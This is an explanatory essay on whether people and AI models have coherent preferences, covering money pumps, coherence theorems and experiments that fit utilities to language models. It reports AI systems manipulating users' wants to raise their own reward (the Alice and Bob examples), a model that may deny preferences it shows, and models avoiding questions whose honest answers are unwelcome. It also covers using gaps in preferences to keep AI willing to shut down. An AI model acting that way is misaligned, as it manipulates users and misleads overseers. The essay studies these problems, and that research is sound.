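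A designer could try to specify the right way to reflect, but Carlsmith doubts that anything determines which way is right. If the choice depends on Ruth's present attitudes, she may be as conflicted about how to reflect as she is about chocolate. Using her improved attitudes instead would be circular, since we would first need to know how to improve them. Requiring her to approve of the process afterwards doesn't help much, because a process that brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could also convince her that it had enlightened her.

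Carlsmith allows that a person's possible reflective selves may agree about a lot. Hardly any of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible, for example. Probably few versions of Ruth would want her to stop visiting her mother, so an assistant could rely on extrapolation there. But the chocolate is the sort of thing they would disagree about.

### Giving every preference some weight

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong then proposed building a utility function out of *partial preferences*, the small comparisons people make in their heads. For example, Ruth imagines an evening with chocolate and one without, and prefers the first. A designer weights these comparisons and combines them, partly using the person's preferences about her own preferences to set the weights. Armstrong wanted a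 good enough result and did not claim that only one was correct.

This proposal would treat Ruth more gently than the others. Her craving counts for less because she wishes to be rid of it, but it still counts, so the assistant might send a small bar. The lemon cake stays on the list, because a preference doesn't have to be deliberate to count.

Kulveit and Hadshar object that bringing in preferences about preferences can just move the conflict to those higher-level preferences. A person may have several stable combinations of preferences and preferences about them, possibly infinitely many. Suppose Ruth's diet counts for slightly more than half in her decisions about food. Her wish to be more disciplined then prevails and raises the diet's share to 90 percent. If that share had started slightly below half, her wish to be easier on herself would have prevailed and cut it to 10 percent. Both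 outcomes are stable because in each case she approves of how much the diet counts. A tiny error in measuring the diet's initial share could then determine how she eats for the rest of her life.

### The inner rational agent

Economists faced the same difficulty when experiments showed that people's choices vary with irrelevant circumstances. Many responded by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, an approach called *preference purification*. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

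Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reply that this view treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can study the shell's biases, but economists assume the agent inside is rational, and nobody explains how it thinks.

They also point out that we can find an inconsistency without knowing which choice was the mistake. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at about $3. Those figures can't both reflect what a mug is worth to a typical student, but we can't tell from them whether $7 is too high or $3 is too low. Nor can we tell whether the Amsterdam employees who ordered more unhealthy snacks when hungry made the mistake then or when they weren't hungry. The case of a shopper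 who overpays for electricity is easier, because the electricity is identical whoever supplies it and cheaper is plainly better, whereas we have no comparable way to rank an apple against a Mars bar.

Complete self-control is the item on Thaler and Sunstein's list that is hard to apply to Ruth. If we say she lacks it on Wednesday, we assume that the diet is what she really wants and that the craving is something that happens to her.

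Infante and colleagues had discussed the philosopher Daniel Hausman as a supporter of purification, but in their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to do without the inner agent by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be the ones Ruth would have if her preferences fitted together, without assuming that an agent inside her is reasoning.

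That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle the choice between the apple and the Mars bar. Ruth's attitudes would fit together if she lost her taste for chocolate, but they would also fit together if she stopped minding about her weight.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the problem as a choice between two axioms. The first is that what is good for a person doesn't change with irrelevant circumstances. The second is that the person is sovereign, so her choices determine what is good for her. If Ruth orders fruit on Sundays and chocolate on Wednesdays, and the day makes no difference to what is good for her, an economist can't accept both axioms.

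### Assistants that change what people want

A powerful assistant could also end the conflict by changing what Ruth wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

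Adding up a person's ratings can favour this kind of influence. In another of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings as Bob gives them, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to collect clicks over a long period have roughly this objective.

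One safeguard is to judge everything by the wants a person had at the start. Ruth's assistant would then have no reason to talk her out of her diet, but it would hold her to Sunday's instructions for ever, even if she later had good reasons to relax them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he signs up, a system that follows his initial wants will keep him that way.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wants should count. Each either rewards influence that people might not want or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing. One of the cautious methods allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

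Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that designers should stop hoping for assistants that leave people's wants alone, because any system people use regularly will shape what they want. They divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values) and would let an assistant improve a person's well-being only within certain limits. One of these is *inner coherence*. If $D_t$ measures how much the layers disagree at time $t$, the total disagreement has to stay below some tolerance $\varepsilon$:

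$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later conflict count for less. Another limit is *reflective endorsement*, which means that the person at the end must not be too unhappy with how things went.

Alice's soothing assistant could pass both tests. Her layers stop disagreeing once she no longer worries about her health, and the changed Alice approves. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and ruling out the assistant would depend mostly on these. Applying them requires a way to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, which is much the same problem as telling brainwashing from reflection.

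### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from their values as situations arise, leave some options unranked, and change. They argue that designers should instead align an AI system with the norms that suit its role. They think AI companies already do something like this, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers mostly judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy them.

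They don't object to a simple reward function for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where shoppers usually know how to trade quality against cost. But a diet can make even buying groceries a hard case. For an assistant that helps someone across much of her life, they look to the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume that it knows what she prefers. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them.

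This approach handles some of Ruth's shopping better than its rivals do, and without a theory of which wants are really hers. The assistant should not advertise chocolate to her when it detects that she is tired. It should not keep her on the diet by mentioning how slim her sister looks, even though that would probably work. It should keep ordering the lemon cake until she says otherwise.

On Wednesday evening, the assistant would remind Ruth of Sunday's instruction and ask whether she still wants the chocolate. If she says yes, the norms conflict, because respect for her autonomy favours sending it and the priority of her values may favour refusing. The assistant's role might settle the matter, since a grocer would sell her the bar but a dietitian wouldn't bring her one. But Ruth arguably asked the assistant to act as a dietitian on Sunday and is asking it to act as a grocer on Wednesday,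 so the designer still has to decide whether she can change its role at nine in the evening after a bad shift.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the exact norms for society to decide collectively, and they recognise that some social norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests. Norms about women's weight are an obvious candidate. An agreed norm that an assistant should help any adult who asks to eat less would suit Ruth well enough on most days, but it could do serious harm to someone with anorexia.

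## Whether inconsistent agents become more coherent

A designer wouldn't need a rule for Wednesday's chocolate if Ruth's desires eventually became consistent. Some writers on AI expect something like this to happen in any sufficiently capable agent. They think inconsistency is temporary because it makes an agent lose things it values, and a clever agent will find a way to prevent those losses.

### The money pump

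The usual illustration is the money pump, which Lichtenstein and Slovic described to students whose prices conflicted with their choices. The simplest version has circular preferences. Suppose Ruth prefers a weekend in Whitby to one in Margate, Margate to Blackpool, and Blackpool to Whitby. She has a ticket for Whitby, and a travel agent offers her swaps at a penny each.

1. She prefers Blackpool to Whitby, so she pays a penny and swaps.
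2. She prefers Margate to Blackpool, so she pays another penny and swaps again.
3. She prefers Whitby to Margate, so she pays a third penny and gets her original ticket back.

She is now 3p poorer and holds the ticket she started with, and the travel agent can begin again.

This works only on someone who treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that Ruth can protect herself if she knows all three offers in advance. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with the Whitby ticket and 3p less. She would rather go to Blackpool, so she swaps once and stops.

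Gustafsson describes a version of the scheme that takes Ruth's money anyway. The travel agent first offers to let her keep the Whitby ticket for a penny, which would end the dealing. If she declines, she can swap it for Margate for free, which would also end the dealing. If she declines that too, she can choose between Blackpool and Whitby for free. Ruth reasons backwards. At the last step she would choose Blackpool, so at the second step she would be choosing between Margate and Blackpool, and would take Margate. Her first choice is therefore between Margate and paying a penny to keep Whitby. She pays the penny, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing every offer. As long as being slightly richer or poorer doesn't change her circular preferences, Gustafsson can lengthen the scheme until she pays over $1,000,000.

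### From the pump to a prediction

Gustafsson wants to show that circular preferences are irrational. Writers on AI want to predict that capable agents will have coherent preferences, and for that they need more premises:

1. Any agent whose preferences break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is open to a sure loss.
2. Such losses are frequent and large enough in practice to be worth preventing.
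3. The agent, or someone with power over it, can detect the inconsistency, regards the result as a loss, and can change the agent's preferences.
4. Making the preferences coherent is the cheapest way to prevent the losses.
5. So capable agents will have coherent preferences.

Several of these conditions appear in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace. Some look doubtful for Ruth. No travel agent knows about her circle, so it has never cost her anything, and if one did start charging her, she would probably stop answering after going round it once. Finding the circle would also take work. If she has opinions about 100 resorts, she would have 4,950 pairs to compare, just to avoid losing a few pence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that for a machine with limited time and computing power, maximising expected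 utility may take more resources than the gain is worth.

### Whether the agent has lost anything

Grace also questions whether an incoherent agent has any standpoint from which the loss is bad. Ruth liked every swap she made. Her preferences fit equally well with saying that she paid 3p for nothing and with saying that she bought three improvements at a penny each. She could conclude that she ought to reform, or that losing 3p was good because each of the three trades was good.

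One inconsistency in an agent's values can spread to others. Suppose Ruth thinks an apple is exactly as good as £1 and also exactly as good as £2. It follows that £1 is as good as £2, and by repeating this reasoning she can show that any sum is as good as any other. Her values for anything she would trade for money then become inconsistent too. In logic, someone who accepts one contradiction can prove any statement. Similarly, an agent that followed all the implications of its inconsistent values could justify becoming more coherent, becoming less coherent, or staying as it was.

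Real people don't follow their values to the end like this. Some of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic confronted changed their answers only after hearing about the money pump, so they saw losing money as a reason to change. The argument seems to work on people who already firmly and consistently prefer more money to less, and who treat their circular preferences as the mistake. It wouldn't work on an agent that was confused about everything, because that agent would have no such preference.

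### Gaps that need not cost anything

Incomplete preferences also break one of the axioms, so the prediction requires a way to extract a sure loss from agents who have them too. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has found one. Writers on AI have often cited theorems as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or else sometimes choose a plan that is worse by its own standards, but Thornley examined these theorems and found none with that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, and the *complete class theorem*, which is, applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

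Rohin Shah replied with a short theorem of his own, proving that an agent can't have circular preferences if nobody can pump money from it. He thought Thornley was reading too much into informal summaries, which always leave out some assumptions. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. They agree that completeness needs a separate defence.

The money pump argument against incomplete preferences is weaker than the one against circular preferences. Ruth can't rank the two flats, even when the rent on one changes by £5 a month. Suppose she has signed for the first at £800 and can swap it for the second, then swap back to the first at £805. Since she doesn't prefer what she has at either point, she might make both swaps and pay an extra £5 a month for the same flat, but her preferences don't compel her to. Thornley suggests a rule that she never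 settle for anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the first flat at £800, she won't take it back at £805, so she keeps the second.

This rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. It could make her do so only if every remaining option were worse than one she had already given up, but she would have foreseen that and not given that option up.

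Gustafsson's arguments assume that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open. Under Thornley's rule, whether Ruth may take the first flat at £805 depends on whether she once had it for £800. Whether or not this is rational, it is a poor reason to predict that capable agents won't follow the rule, because remembering an old offer is easy. Whether they follow it also matters for Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume complete preferences.

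In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a reason to close them. They imagine two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes can leave them stuck with mushroom.

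So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up the veto that was blocking a trade. Suppose that over a year this turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but ten mushroom pizzas have been replaced by pepperoni, which they both prefer. (If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can make each concession apply only with a certain probability, chosen so that the amount of anchovy stays the same.) The pair now has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the parts of any agent with such gaps in its preferences gain by making deals until the gaps close.

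They present the argument as a sketch and acknowledge some problems with it. John and David might not find a deal if they expected different offers. The two are also farsighted when they sign the contract but shortsighted when they trade, since each vetoes any swap that is worse for him at that moment. Thornley objected that a pair who looked ahead when trading wouldn't need a contract. They could follow what he calls the Caprice Rule, which forbids a series of trades if another available series is at least as good for both and better for one. Under this rule, they would accept the anchovy if they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow.

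Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley replied that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. If there is an even chance of a pepperoni offer later, accepting anchovy now means accepting a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni, which the pair can compare with mushroom. If they can't rank the gamble against mushroom, they may keep the mushroom and then learn they could have had pepperoni. One participant in the discussion saw this as a loss that the pair should prevent. Thornley disagreed, and his view seems better, because the gamble could also have left them with anchovy, which John likes less than mushroom.

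*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a similar rule and never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future. The rule also doesn't gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences as it makes more choices. Petersen imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off, we can predict which one it will reach, but that doesn't mean it had a preference when it started. In practice, some gaps may close if the agent comes across options it had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit on how many can.

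The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps in an AI system's preferences, meaning pairs of options it can't compare, to keep it willing to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues also think safe AI systems need incomplete preferences. But Thornley concedes that such a system may have no reason to preserve its gaps. If it came to prefer one option in such a pair, it would never choose anything it now considers worse.

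### How strong the pressure is

Even if no theorem requires agents to be coherent, losses from inconsistency may still push them in that direction. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this could happen. An agent might notice its own inconsistency and correct it. Designers or training processes might favour coherent agents because they do better. And coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

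To show what self-correction would involve, Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go in the mornings. Someone could invent a utility function that this behaviour perfectly satisfies, as they could for any behaviour, perhaps by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to things. Grace replies that what is going on inside the assistant matters. If it really wants its user to have both a gym membership and money, but weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change. She compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same, but only the second is likely to drive off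 once the couple settles the argument.

Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to end up with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. If the number of blue balls it would trade for a red one varies from ten to fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. She also expects it to waste less effort, as a company would if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans. She therefore thinks that pressure to be coherent is probably also pressure to pursue goals.

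Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to respond to it, and many still break the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. This is some evidence that the pressure is weak, but Grace warns against applying it directly to machines. Computers have quickly learned to do things that took far longer to evolve, and some human inconsistency may have been useful, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. Becoming consistent may also be much easier for a program that can edit its own preferences than for Ruth, who can't delete her craving for cigarettes. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases.

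### What experience and schooling do

Ruth can still learn from her mistakes, and markets are a good place to look for such learning because mistakes there cost money. Economists have often studied the *endowment effect*, in which people value a thing more once they own it, as the students with the coffee mugs did. In one test, each person gets one of two goods at random and can swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should swap, but usually fewer do.

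In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) studied people in two real marketplaces and found that the endowment effect faded as they gained experience. List also tested whether this was only because people without the effect are more likely to become regular traders, and concluded that experience itself played a significant part. In a later paper with the same title, List (2011) gave people market experience as part of the experiment, so they hadn't chosen it themselves. Experience alone was enough to remove the effect.

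It is less clear that the traders' preferences had changed. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010), Engelmann and Hollard distinguish between being unsure which good you like better and being unsure about trading itself. They suspect that doubts about trading do more to stop people from swapping. If so, experienced dealers may have known what they liked all along and simply become comfortable with trading.

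Experience also seems to remove some inconsistencies but not others. Ariely and colleagues found that irrelevant numbers still affected what people would pay after several market rounds. List found that even professional sports card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less than a smaller set it contained.

Schooling might have a broader effect. Choi, Kariv and colleagues found that better educated people in the Netherlands made more consistent choices, but that doesn't show that education was the cause. Kim and colleagues (2018) tested for a causal effect with a randomised trial in Malawi, which J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi* summarises. In 2012 they picked classrooms at random in 33 public secondary schools and gave the girls in them a year's tuition and a small stipend, worth about $70 each. Four years later, they asked the young women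 to allocate money between options that differed in risk or in when they paid out, and scored how consistent the choices were.

Among girls who had been in ninth grade, the support raised consistency scores by 3.3 percentage points for choices about risk and 3.1 for choices about timing, which implies a rise in the timing score from about 84 to 87 out of 100. These girls had also been much less likely to drop out of school. Those who had been in tenth grade gained little at school from the support, and their later choices were no more consistent. This suggests that the schooling helped, not just the money. Changes in cognitive ability, personality and economic preferences accounted for only about a third of the improvement.

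An English study found no such effect. In 1972 England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for anyone born after 1 September 1957. For *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (2019), Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce asked 2,700 people born within three years of that date to make 25 choices about risk, with real money at stake. The reform had affected people's qualifications and incomes but made no difference to the quality of their decisions. Perhaps extra schooling helps most where many children get little of it, or its benefits fade over the decades. Even the Malawian result is a modest gain on a test taken in one sitting, and neither study shows that school makes people better at sticking to plans such as a diet.

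### Whether intelligence makes agents less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes a "hot mess theory", which is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argues that pursuing a single well-defined goal constrains behaviour very strongly, and that this constraint should be harder for more intelligent systems to satisfy because they are more complex.

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, who all had or were working towards doctorates and had experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in total. Five people then ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One volunteer both made a list and ranked intelligence.) He asked the coherence group to judge how well each entity's behaviour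 could be explained as optimising "a single fixed utility function", and how free it was of self-undermining behaviour. He didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them.

The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This was true among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models, although the groups differed. At the same level of intelligence, the raters considered the models of early 2023 far less coherent than living creatures.

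Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and acknowledges its weaknesses. The raters were few and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed widely, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. People may also find clever animals harder to understand. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its reasons for acting.

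The question's wording makes this problem worse because it combines having many aims with having conflicting aims. An anemone does so little that a very short utility function describes its behavior. Ruth wants dozens of things and would look messier even if none of her wants conflicted. Education isn't the same as intelligence, but the Dutch result, which came from actual choices, fits poorly with a general rule that cleverer agents are less coherent.

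Even if the hot mess theory is true, capable agents could still be effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80 to 40 percent, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 40. He also allows that the trend might reverse in agents intelligent enough to examine and correct their own behaviour. He proposed replacing the raters' opinions with measurements, such as how much a model's performance varies when small details of its task change. The "Hot Mess" experiments of 2026 measured the incoherence of AI models directly.

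## Whether AI models with inconsistent preferences pursue goals

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question in 30 separate conversations, and it will have no memory of its earlier answers. People can remember theirs, so in the experiments on people, memory alone could have made a shopper's answers look consistent. Memory can't be the reason if a model's answers in thousands of separate conversations fit a single ranking.

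Writers on AI disagree about whether such a ranking would show that a model wants anything. Experiments since 2025 have also given conflicting results about how consistent the rankings are.

### Arguments about whether AI systems want anything

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training leaves a model with a messy set of drives that nobody designed. The notes to an interview with Soares, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), call them "alien drives". Yudkowsky and Soares think these drives can still steer a model toward goals, as people's drives do.

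Fortnow questions treating an AI system as though it had preferences, though he writes on Computational Complexity that he has no doubt "a crafty sentient AI hellbent on destroying humanity" could succeed. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suspects that this treatment comes from a habit of thought. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that every intelligence people have known arose through biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence in general.

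In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws on Drexler to distinguish two meanings of "goal". He thinks evolved creatures have drives that stay the same across contexts and come with a deep impulse for self-preservation, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. Boudry observes that a language model will sit idle indefinitely if nobody asks it anything.

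A model's inactivity when it isn't running is weak evidence against its having goals, since Ruth does no accountancy while she is asleep. The relevant evidence is what the model does while it is running. Calling a language model's targets programmed is also misleading, because developers train the model and don't write its targets down. But Boudry's remark about context suggests a good test, which is whether a model's apparent wants persist when the setting changes. If they disappear with every change, an observer could predict the model's behaviour just as well from a list of responses to particular prompts as from goals.

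### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Many of the later experiments respond to one by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

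To fit utilities to the answers, they used a close relative of noisy rationality. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$, and its utility on any one occasion varies around that average with variance $v_x$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P_{xy} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than a kayak's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time.

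These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues ran two further tests for something closer to steering toward preferred outcomes. The first used 20 scenarios in which some starting situations were more likely than others to lead to a good ending. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to the endings they were likely to produce. The second used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

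Developers would not have chosen some of the preferences. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They observe that the model may deny any such preference if someone asks it outright, much as Ruth would deny competing with her sister.

The study may make the models look more coherent than they are, for two reasons. First, Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that preferences are complete, but a forced choice can't reveal gaps. Second, a model with few circles may still not stick to a plan. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, which the researchers interpret as the model giving considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also explains why Ruth plans to write her assignment and then goes to the pub. A model could therefore rank outcomes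 without any circles and still undo its own plans.

### How good predictions and systematic violations can both hold

Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even if only 1 percent of them were circles, there would be about 207,000. Whether this matters depends on whether the circles are random or follow a pattern.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested how models' preferences changed as outcomes gradually improved. They had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each of a set of statements from the earlier study, forming seven-step ladders. For example, a ladder about press freedom might run from a government that jails its critics to one that protects them by law. After several checks, they kept 100 ladders and compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a small gain in press freedom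 to some other outcome, it should also prefer a large gain to that outcome.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. When they compared ladder steps with other statements, they should never have chosen a better step less often than a worse one, but this held all the way up the ladder in only 59.5 percent of cases.

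Even so, a statement's position on the ladder was a good predictor of choices the researchers had held back. When they compared an occasion on which the model chose the ladder statement with one on which it didn't, their formula gave that choice a higher probability on the first occasion about 92 percent of the time. With the steps shuffled, this fell to 66 percent.

These figures are compatible because a ladder has six steps up, and one wrong step makes the whole ladder fail. If each step went the right way 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would go the right way only 61 percent of the time. The test is strict, since a drop of one choice in 20 is enough to fail a ladder. But it is also lenient, because a model that always chose the ladder statement, however weak, would never show a drop and would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 percent,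 but its curves were notably flat, so part of its apparent coherence may reflect indifference to how good the outcome was.

Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were more coherent. The middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 scored higher than the largest. Letting the three GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped more than increasing their size. It raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, although it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, by about 9.

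Some of the failures in *Incoherent Values?* could still be random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested for this directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven models compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels of the options so that none of these could explain the results.

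Suppose that a model has one ranking, A above B above C, and that random errors affect every item equally and independently. It should then choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B or B over C, because A and C are furthest apart:

$$P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$$

A model that chose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 60 percent of the time would break this rule. Yet the ranking A > B > C would still correctly predict its more common choice in every pair. A researcher who checked only those predictions would report perfect accuracy and miss the violation.

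In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than random error could explain. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows some of these violations because it lets errors be larger for some outcomes than for others, but it rules out the circular preferences they also found. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

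The researchers suggest that a model has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions, like the professor whose preferred meeting place depended on where she had just taught. For example, a model that uses the ranking ABC 60 percent of the time and CAB the other 40 percent will always choose A over B. But it will choose A over C only 60 percent of the time, which breaks the rule even though neither ranking contains a circle.

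To test this, they fitted a formula that allowed up to five rankings and used it to predict choices between pairs of items that they had left out. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The largest gains were on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", whose members have absorbed the values of different writers. But a model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings, which together accounted for 41 percent of its answers, and near the bottom in its main one. This presumably reflects confusion about Denver's population rather than conflicting values. Some of the disagreement over whom to sacrifice could also reflect confusion.

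The number of rankings is also uncertain. In simulations, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five, and the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas was nearly five. Errors that tend to occur together could also produce the same data. An observer who only wants to predict a model's choices can use several rankings without deciding what they are, just as she could use two goals to predict the infected ant's behavior.

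### What models choose when they have to do the work

A model can state a preference between imaginary outcomes without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. In the first experiment, the models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. For most jobs, the largest choice was between 80 and 160 items. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing crossword clues. When the jobs were the same length, the models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models.

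In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers created 20 others by letting models write about anything and then deriving questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to the rest. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

In the third experiment, models chose between professional tasks. They preferred scientific and technical work most and real estate least. Across these experiments, circular preferences were rarer in more capable models, as Mazeika and colleagues also found.

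Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, for instance, and have no obvious reason to teach them to dislike real estate. If they are right, the results count against Boudry's claim that AI systems want only what people have programmed into them, at least if wanting just means being disposed to choose.

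However, the leisure result could arise simply because a model that tends to write a certain kind of essay picks the question that calls for it, just as the dieter eats the cookie in front of him. All three experiments also left both options open, so they didn't test whether models would get around an obstacle, as Ruth did when her college cancelled her course.

### Whether preferences carry over to other behaviour

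If a model has an outcome as its goal, we might expect it to work harder when good work would bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first asked the models to choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. A single ranking for each model and topic predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held out for testing.

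The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations. Each prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, three AI judges picked the better of two entries, one written for an outcome the model had ranked highly and one for an outcome it had ranked low. The judges didn't know about the outcomes.

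The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect differences in quality.

| Comparison | Share won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
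| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

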